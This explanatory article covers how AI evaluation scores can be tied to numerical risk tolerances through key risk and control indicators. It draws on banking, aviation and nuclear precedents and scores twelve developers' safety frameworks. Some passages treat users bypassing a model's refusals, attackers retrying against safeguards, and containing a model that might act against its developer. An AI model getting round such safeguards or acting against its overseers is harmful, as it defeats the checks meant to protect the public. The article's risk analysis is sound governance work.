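# Key risk indicators that tie AI evaluation scores to quantified risk tolerances

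## What is a key risk indicator?

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk. Banks have used KRIs for years. A bank cannot observe how close it is to a large fraud or a processing failure, so it tracks measures such as staff turnover and customer complaints, and acts when they get too high. Since 2024, risk-management researchers have proposed using AI models' test scores in the same way. For example, a model's score on a set of hacking tasks would be used to estimate the damage that criminals will do with the model's help, and a company or regulator would compare that estimate with a limit it had set in advance.

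### What a test score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Many are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of scored tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 problems from hacking competitions, so a model that solves 24 of them scores 60%.

Some of the most important safety tests are hard to build because the experiments they stand in for are too dangerous to run. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group succeeded. Because that would mean making and releasing weapons, evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with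 a safer organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, advising participants by chat, to find out which steps expert help makes a difference to. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often gave the model much simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

Quick tests of this kind are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but one that answers them all may still be no real help in the laboratory. Scores also understate a model's abilities when testers prompt it less effectively than a determined criminal would, and overstate them when the model's training data included the answers.

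### From capability to risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk, following an international safety standard, as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Estimating either one requires a risk scenario, which is a specified path to harm with an actor, a target and a method. For example, a gang uses an AI model to write malware, gets the malware into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. "AI makes cybercrime worse" is too vague to count as a scenario. A risk model breaks the scenario into risk factors, such as the number of gangs or the chance that one step of the attack succeeds, and combines estimates of those factors into an estimate of harm. The output is often expected harm, which is the average harm per year with each outcome weighted by its probability.

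Gangs attacked hospitals before language models existed, so the total does not isolate what AI adds. Modellers therefore estimate the risk twice, once without useful AI help for attackers and once with it. The first estimate is the baseline, and the difference between the two is the uplift.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers a comparison with a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Other developers compare their models with those of their rivals. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each new model can add almost nothing to what competitors already offer while all of them grow more dangerous.

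Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company or society has decided not to exceed, ideally stated as a probability and a severity per year.

### Where the indicators come from

The vocabulary comes from operational risk management, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee, which writes international guidance on bank supervision, introduced principles for it in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and 2021, according to the BIS summary *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*. In its current guidance, *Operational risk* (2026), the Committee describes metrics that give banks early warning and says that effective ones link clearly to particular risks and controls. The idea has spread well beyond banks. Beasley, Branson and Hancock wrote *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk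 Management* for companies of every kind.

The Institute of Operational Risk, in *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), requires a risk indicator to have an explicit relationship to a specific risk. Customer complaints qualify because a rise in complaints suggests that something in a bank's processes is going wrong. An indicator is "key" when it tracks an especially important risk, or tracks a risk especially well. It should also be a number that staff can collect the same way each time, since verbal ratings are easy to misread and manipulate. Managers then set thresholds for it. In one of the Institute's examples, staff turnover above 20% is reported to the operational risk committee, and above 25% to the board.

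A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well safeguards are working, such as the number of user access rights at a bank that are overdue for review. The same figure can be a KCI for one team and a KRI for another. The number of unconfirmed trades at a bank is a KCI for the team that confirms trades with the other party, because it counts work the team has failed to finish. It is a KRI for the team that settles the trades afterwards, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail.

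*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to AI. Its main KRI is a model's performance on chosen tasks, but it also recommends that developers monitor external signals, such as criminals' growing use of language models. One of its KCIs is how often users bypass a model's refusals, and each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must meet. The Basel Committee uses "risk tolerance" for the variation a bank will accept around its chosen appetite for risk, whereas the framework uses it for the limit itself.

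The analogy with banking is limited because AI has very little history of losses and near misses, as Touzet and colleagues point out, and one hopes it never acquires much for catastrophic harms. A bank that doubts whether turnover predicts fraud can check its own records. For AI, the explicit relationship that the Institute asks for has to come largely from a risk model and expert judgment. AI also shares a problem with banking, which the Institute describes by citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Managers start to manage the indicator and lose sight of the risk.

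### The if-then pattern

AI developers already tie test results to action more directly, through what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if necessary until they are. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could deploy a model that fell well short of the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, were in place. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. "High" covers capabilities that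 could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open unprecedented routes.

The pattern is attractive because people can adopt it with little agreement about AI risk and without first estimating the probability of catastrophe. Karnofsky argues that someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who doubts they will ever arrive can sign the same commitment, because the expensive measures are required only if the capability appears.

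In practice, it has become hard to determine whether the "if" condition has been met. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. In February, Anthropic (2026) had described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, saying that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached it, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company liked. A test that can rule out a capability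 only when a model fails it is of little use once models pass.

Anthropic rewrote its policy that same month. According to Williams and Freund, the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, and turned some of its strictest planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One of its reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic keeps its thresholds but concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them.

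### Why a threshold is not a measure of risk

Even if tests always gave a clear result, they would not be enough to show that a safeguard is sufficient. That also requires knowing how much risk remains with the safeguard in place and how much is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that companies were setting limits on capability without making clear whether those limits kept risk acceptable. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk standards and found that the frameworks mostly lacked a way to translate test results into likelihood and severity. The researchers could not tell whether a given tier for biological weapons and the same tier for AI research represented similar amounts of risk. Touzet and colleagues argued that a capability score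 is an input to a risk model, and that developers have largely not gone beyond measuring it.

The two countries and all the figures in this example are imaginary. A model scores 60% on Cybench, and its help doubles the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs able to attack | 100 | 300 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success, baseline | 5% | 10% |
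| Chance of success with the model | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year, baseline | $10 million | $600 million |
| Expected harm per year with the model | $20 million | $1,200 million |
| Uplift per year | $10 million | $600 million |

Country B has three times as many capable gangs as country A, and each gang attacks twice as often because victims there tend to pay. Its defences let through twice the share of attacks, and each successful attack does five times the damage. These differences multiply, so the same model, with the same 60% score, adds sixty times as much harm in B as in A. A government that would tolerate an extra $100 million a year in harm could allow the model in country A as it is, but in country B it would need safeguards that remove five-sixths of the uplift.

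Developers who don't state a risk tolerance still accept some level of risk. Campos and colleagues argue that they set this level implicitly through the safeguards they choose, so outsiders cannot tell what it is. To gauge how common the problem is, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median total score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of numbers.

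Those scores partly measure how far companies had adopted SaferAI's approach, because the reviewers work at SaferAI, a risk-management research group, and took their criteria from the framework that Campos and colleagues wrote there. The reviewers also graded documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The review predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, under which the company publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk. That is a step towards what the researchers want, but the policy's weapons thresholds still use phrases such as "significantly help" and give no probability.

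Not all the critics want to replace capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to determine whether a company releases a model. They advise stating a limit on risk, using a risk model to work out the capability at which an AI model would exceed it, and then relying mainly on that capability threshold from day to day. This order seems right, because a threshold derived from even a weak risk model at least comes with assumptions that others can challenge.

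Most later work builds on that idea. Koessler and her co-authors published their work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2024. SaferAI supplied the terms KRI and KCI in early 2025, and by the end of that year had also published the study of risk modelling by Touzet and colleagues and the review of company frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) was a collaboration between SaferAI, Oxford, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and more than a dozen other institutions. It covers each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where experts agree on what to do but companies have not yet done it.

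## How is a tolerable level of risk stated?

A company that wants to replace words like "severe" and "acceptable" with numbers must first decide what the numbers should limit. The simplest choice is expected harm. For example, a company might accept no more than $100 million a year in added damage on average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of cyber and biological misuse on expected harm in order to compare companies' differently worded thresholds on one scale.

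Another option is to cap the exceedance probability, which is the yearly probability of exceeding a stated loss. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the limit is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage.

Where severity is hard to measure, a company can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They regard this as a short-term substitute for a fully numerical tolerance. Such a limit depends heavily on how the harm is described, since "damage critical infrastructure" could cover both a brief local power cut and a month-long national blackout.

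### When two caps disagree

Campos and colleagues describe a numerical tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which suggests a limit on expected harm, but their examples cap the chance of a large loss. The same risk can meet one of these limits and exceed the other.

In an invented example, yearly losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so most years are fairly mild and a few are terrible. The median loss is $10 million, and the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm is 2.

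The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e raised to half the squared log standard deviation. Here that is $10 million × e², or about $74 million. A loss of $500 million is 50 times the median. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.91, which is 1.96 log standard deviations above the median, so the chance of losing more than $500 million in a year is about 2.5%.

| Measure | Value | Limit | Result |
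|---|---|---|---|
| Median yearly loss | $10 million | None set | |
| Expected yearly loss | $74 million | $100 million | Passes |
| Chance of losing over $500 million in a year | 2.5% | 1% | Fails |

Rare years with very large losses raise the mean loss to more than seven times the median. The 2.5% of years with losses above $500 million account for about half of the expected harm. Safeguards that halved every loss would reduce expected harm to $37 million, but the chance of losing over $500 million would still be about 1.1%, slightly over the limit.

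A risk can also exceed the cap on expected harm without ever breaching the $500 million line. For example, a steady loss of $400 million every year is four times the cap.

Neither cap is enough on its own. A cap on expected harm treats a guaranteed loss of $50 million as equal to a 5% chance of losing $1 billion, although society may find a $1 billion loss much harder to absorb. An exceedance cap ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a loss of $501 million counts the same as one of $500 billion. Regulators in other industries often address this by setting several limits, with lower permitted frequencies for accidents that kill more people. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators limiting deaths use several limits much more commonly than a single pair of numbers. AI developers could do the same for financial losses.

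### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known precedent comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under its 1988 guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

That conversion makes the rule look stricter than it is, because the limit applies separately to each type of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours caused by all of an aircraft's systems combined. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The overall objective works out to about one accident in 1,100 years of continuous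 flight.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In frameworks of this kind, an operator whose risk falls between these thresholds must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

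Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, an engineering consultancy's account of an earlier revision, explains that the regulator renamed the upper number from "Basic Safety Limit" to "Basic Safety Level". Apart from limits set in law, the numbers became targets to meet as far as reasonably practicable.

A risk limit also needs a time period and a geographic area. Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. US nuclear regulators set one limit for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year window could miss it. They also think the limit may have to cover the whole world, because AI companies sell their services worldwide.

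The precedents are less helpful for choosing the number itself. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and many accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator could therefore use precedent to defend almost any number in that range.

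The alternative is to weigh costs and benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure the benefit of aviation, calculated the ratio of that benefit to aviation deaths, and applied the ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may not be reflected in the developer's revenue.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

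Once a company has a risk limit, it can estimate each model's risk and compare the estimate with the limit before release. Most other industries use risk limits in this direct way, but Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use them mainly to set capability thresholds.

Their first reason for having a risk limit is that it concerns harm itself, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. A limit also puts different dangers in the same units. Without common units, a company might unknowingly set its cyber threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biological one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the risk estimate and then decide it was acceptable all along.

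A risk limit can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. As of 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set that way may be too strict if few attackers can access the model, or if society has improved its defences.

The main argument against relying on risk limits is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to draw on, and knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or giving each assessor only one step of an attack to estimate. An assessor who sees only the odds of acquiring a pathogen, for example, would find it harder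 to skew the overall estimate.

For these reasons, they want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding the limit might trigger extra evaluations, or a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the model's release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

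This last allowance is risky because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk. The company should at least have to publish its reason.

The argument for relying on capability thresholds has also weakened since 2024. It assumes that capability evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates, but by 2026, as the previous section described, both Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to rule out that models had crossed their thresholds. This doesn't make risk estimates more reliable, but it reduces the advantage of capability evaluations over them.

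### Who should set the limit

The researchers largely agree that governments should set the tolerable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want them to do it through democratic processes. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts convened by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, especially on the most capable systems.

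Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set beforehand. They deliberately leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers.

Until a government acts, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they reviewed had combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set the threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It was unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, and no company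 had documented a process for choosing a tolerance.

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also define catastrophic risk by severity, without a numerical limit on likelihood. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition does not mark a model's risk as intolerable, whether its chance of causing such an event is 10% per year or one in a million.

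The dollar figure in SB 53 also refers to a single incident. Five thousand ransomware attacks that each cost $1 million would do $5 billion of damage in a year, but none would come close to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a benchmark for yearly expected harm, and they warn that this doesn't match the law's per-incident measure.

SB 53's penalties don't impose a shared limit either. Stelling and colleagues report that developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation of their own frameworks, so a developer that has never stated a tolerance can't be fined for exceeding it. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking developers for risk acceptance criteria, though they write the criteria themselves.

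### Dividing the budget

Someone who has set an overall limit still has to divide it among the ways harm could happen. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants to focus on coding could allot more of its permitted risk to cyberattack scenarios, leaving less for other scenarios.

The aviation rule, with its hundred failure conditions, already works like this. US rocket launch regulators did the opposite. They used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A limit that looks strict may therefore be lax if it covers only one of many scenarios.

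Expected harm is the easiest kind of tolerance to divide, because expected harms add up. If the expected harm is $60 million a year from cyberattacks and $40 million from biological attacks, the total is $100 million. Exceedance probabilities are harder to divide. If three independent scenarios each have a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage, the chance that at least one of them will is almost 3%. The chance that their combined losses pass $500 million is higher, since several smaller losses can together exceed that amount.

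The same arithmetic applies to companies. If twelve developers each kept their own risk of a $500 million loss to 1% per year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such a loss would be about 11%. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, while most discussion is about one company at a time. A limit on society's total risk would have to be divided among developers before any of them could use it.

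In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) instead divide the budget by component. Their proposed system continually estimates how much of a deployed AI system's risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models, and requires the total to stay within the combined budget. One component may therefore exceed its share if the others are below theirs. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the split is an accounting device, and that a system's behaviour may not reveal which component caused a problem. Dividing by scenario is more useful for setting a capability threshold, because a developer needs to know how much risk it can accept from cyberattacks before it can work out which hacking score is too high.

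Under a budget, either the developer or a regulator could choose the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe an approach in which the developer picks any combination that reduces risk to the required level, which gives it an incentive to find cheaper ones. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards at each level of risk, regardless of cost. That may be better while nobody can reliably measure how well safeguards work, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost against safety. Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer that is larger where measurement error is greater.

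### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A limit on the total cost of cybercrime would make developers responsible for harm they had no part in. For dangers that AI makes worse, Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the risk that AI adds, called uplift or marginal risk. They want it stated as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that for loss of control over an AI system, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

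There is disagreement about which baseline to use when measuring an increase in risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several in use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the reduction would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

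This makes some sense, because restricting a model may achieve little if criminals can already use another one for the same attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the argument to models whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

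Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to know what its rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies already find it hard to evaluate their own. Even a correct comparison could mislead. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless developer adds to them. Attackers can also combine models that have different strengths. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, and an airline would be unlikely to win permission to relax its safety measures by citing a competitor's higher death toll.

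The more serious problem is that the baseline moves, which is why Stelling and colleagues worry about weakening standards. Suppose developers accept up to $100 million a year of added harm relative to the best model already available. If ten models come out in turn and each adds $90 million, every one passes, but together they add $900 million a year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" when developers compare each open-weight release with the last.

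Marginal risk can mislead even when the baseline stays fixed. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept is now used to justify unacceptable risk-taking, and the discussion there includes an example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If those are risks of catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 99.2%. Removing any one developer would lower that chance only to 96%, so each could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points.

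Comparing a model with its competitors can help a company decide whether holding it back would reduce risk, but judging whether the total risk is tolerable requires a fixed baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fixed baseline of no significant AI use, and defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully. This measures the effect of AI as a whole, so a regulator who adopted it would still have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to each developer.

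## How are risk indicators paired with control indicators?

To let developers check whether they are staying within their chosen risk tolerance, Campos and colleagues translate it into paired thresholds for key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Developers' if-then commitments already pair capabilities with safeguards, but in this approach the risk tolerance determines how strong the safeguards must be.

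### The steps

Under the framework, a developer does the following:

1. It sets a risk tolerance.
2. It models the ways its AI could cause harm.
3. It uses the risk model to choose KRI thresholds and to work out the KCI threshold that each one requires.
4. It measures both kinds of indicator during training and after release, and strengthens its safeguards when a score reaches a KRI threshold.
5. If the safeguards can't meet the KCI threshold, it halts development until they do.

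Campos and colleagues suggest setting a KRI threshold with a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts. The experts would say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would form a benchmark whose scores had a real-world meaning from the start.

Developers can do most of this work before the final training run. They can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to predict which thresholds the model will cross. This gives them a head start on safeguards that can take a long time to build, such as protection against theft. Doing the work early also means they choose the thresholds before a release date puts them under commercial pressure.

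Measuring the KRIs and open-ended red-teaming can begin only once the AI model exists. In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for dangers that the risk model missed. For instance, modellers might have assumed that an AI model can help a weapon-maker only with what it learned in training. If testers find that it can also learn from long documents that a user supplies, the developer has to revise the risk model and perhaps the thresholds.

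Developers need to repeat the measurements because better prompts and tools can make a finished model more capable. Campos and colleagues want developers to test at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. Testers should try at least as hard as a real attacker to draw out the model's full capabilities, so that it doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed.

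The halting rule covers development as well as release because a developer could lose control of an AI model while still training it, whereas an aircraft endangers people only once it flies.

### How two values determine the third

For any tolerance and KRI threshold, there is a minimum KCI threshold. More generally, choosing any two of the three determines the third.

In an invented example, a company limits the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 1% per year. Its risk model puts the chance without safeguards at 2% for an AI model that scores 40% on a hacking benchmark, and at 4% for one that scores 60%. If safeguards reduce risk in proportion to the share of attackers they stop, then:

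remaining risk = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of attackers stopped)

| What the company fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1%, KRI threshold at a score of 60% | Safeguards must stop 75% of attackers |
| Tolerance of 1%, safeguards that stop 50% of attackers | The model's score must not exceed 40% |
| Score of 60%, safeguards that stop 50% of attackers | The company is accepting a 2% risk, whatever tolerance it has stated |

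Campos and colleagues expect the second row to be the usual case for developers. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers have to work with those available and limit the model's capabilities.

The required level of safeguards will be wrong if the risk model is wrong. If the true risk at a score of 60% were 8% rather than 4%, safeguards that stopped 75% of attackers would leave a risk of 2%, and the company would need to stop 87.5% to stay within its 1% tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

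Campos and colleagues illustrate a complete pair with a fictional rule: once a model reaches 60% on Cybench, its developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The level comes from a RAND scale of how well a company protects its model from theft. A company at level 3 can probably keep out organised criminals.

According to a footnote, establishing such links with current methods "remains challenging" and will require better quantitative risk assessment. The example also leaves out misuse by paying users. Security level 3 makes a model harder to steal, but it does not stop a criminal from paying to use it. For a model sold to the public, the rule would need a second KCI that measured protection against misuse.

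### When attackers can try again

The 75% in the first row of the table is a share of attackers, and an attacker who is stopped once can usually try again. Suppose each attacker can make ten attempts, each attempt has the same independent chance of getting past the safeguard, and one success is enough. To stop 75% of attackers, the safeguard must stop all ten attempts by each of them. If it stops a share *p* of attempts, then *p*¹⁰ must equal 0.75, so it must stop about 97% of attempts.

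| Single tries stopped | Attackers who succeed within ten tries | Remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 65% | 2.6% |
| 97.2% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.4% |

A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts leaves the company's risk at more than two and a half times its tolerance. If attackers could make a hundred attempts each, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.7% of them to keep the risk within tolerance. The definition of a key control indicator (KCI) therefore has to state whether it counts attempts or attackers. Tests of safeguards often count attempts, whereas the risk model requires the number of attackers who eventually succeed.

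The developer can also limit the number of tries, for example by closing accounts that keep making dangerous requests. If each attacker got only three tries, the safeguard would need to block about 91% of tries.

In practice, an attacker's attempts are unlikely to be independent. If a safeguard stops them all for the same reason, further attempts add little to the chance of success, and the required figure falls back towards 75%. If attackers learn from each failure or share methods that work, even 97% could be too low. Testing single attempts can't show which case is closer to the truth, so a developer also needs tests in which skilled people keep trying.

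### Containment, deployment and assurance

Campos and colleagues want KCIs for three types of safeguard. One type, containment, controls who can get hold of the model. Most containment measures involve information security, but they also include isolating a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Where there is no continuous measure of containment, a developer can use security levels based on how hard it would be for different attackers to steal the model. Outside auditors would have to confirm the level.

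Deployment measures limit the harm people can do with the model, or that it can do by accident. They include filters on inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and checks on customers' identities. A deployment KCI could be the model's score on a test of how easily users can bypass its refusals, or the number of times users do so each month after release. But a fall in the monthly count could mean either that fewer users are bypassing refusals or that the developer is catching fewer of them.

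Assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, but this argument fails once the model has them. One possible key control indicator (KCI) for assurance is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately enough. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that could provide a strong guarantee for a large language model, so they asked developers for credible plans to create one. Their halting rule, applied strictly, would require a developer to stop if its model needed such a guarantee.

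They see a KCI partly as a way to sum up the effect of several safeguards in one number, so that a developer can decide how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. This works less well when attackers have more than one route. Suppose half a percentage point of the 4% risk in the example comes from people who would steal the model and run it without safeguards. Deployment measures can reduce only the other 3.5 points. To bring the total down to 1%, those measures would have to stop about 86% of the remaining attackers instead of 75%, unless the company also improved its security.

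The risk can also rise while the model stays the same, so Campos and colleagues recommend external KRIs. They suggest tracking criminals' use of AI and changes in the tools and software that people connect to models. If better tools raised the risk at a score of 60% from 4% to 6%, safeguards would have to stop 83% of attackers. Developers could also set thresholds for real incidents after release, in case the risk model underestimates the risk.

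### How twelve developers scored

Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve developers' policies and scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

In the part of the review that covers tolerances, KRIs and KCIs, the median score was 17% and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would have reached only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts. The figure for risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, was 75%. Companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but nobody has yet worked out how to do much of the risk analysis.

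| Criterion | Scores |
|---|---|
| KRI thresholds in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta led with 50% |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Tracking of external risks | Google DeepMind led with 50%; ten scored 10% or less |
| Containment KCIs in words | G42 led with 90%; OpenAI scored 10% |
| Containment KCIs in numbers | Google DeepMind scored 50%; ten scored 0% |
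| Deployment KCIs in words | OpenAI led with 75%; Meta scored 10% |
| Deployment KCIs in numbers | Nobody scored above 10% |
| Assurance KCIs | OpenAI led with 50%; eight scored 0% |
| Justification that each pair keeps risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind led with 50%; six scored 10% or less |
| Commitment to halt development | Four developers led with 50%; eight scored 25% or less |

The most important gap is in numerical deployment KCIs. No developer had committed to a limit such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass its safeguards below 1%. Without such a figure, nobody can do the calculation in the invented example for a real model.

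xAI's experience may help explain why numbers are rare. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out.

SaferAI wrote the standard and had also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third overall and scored highest for containment KCIs stated in words. The reviewers disclose SaferAI's involvement and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

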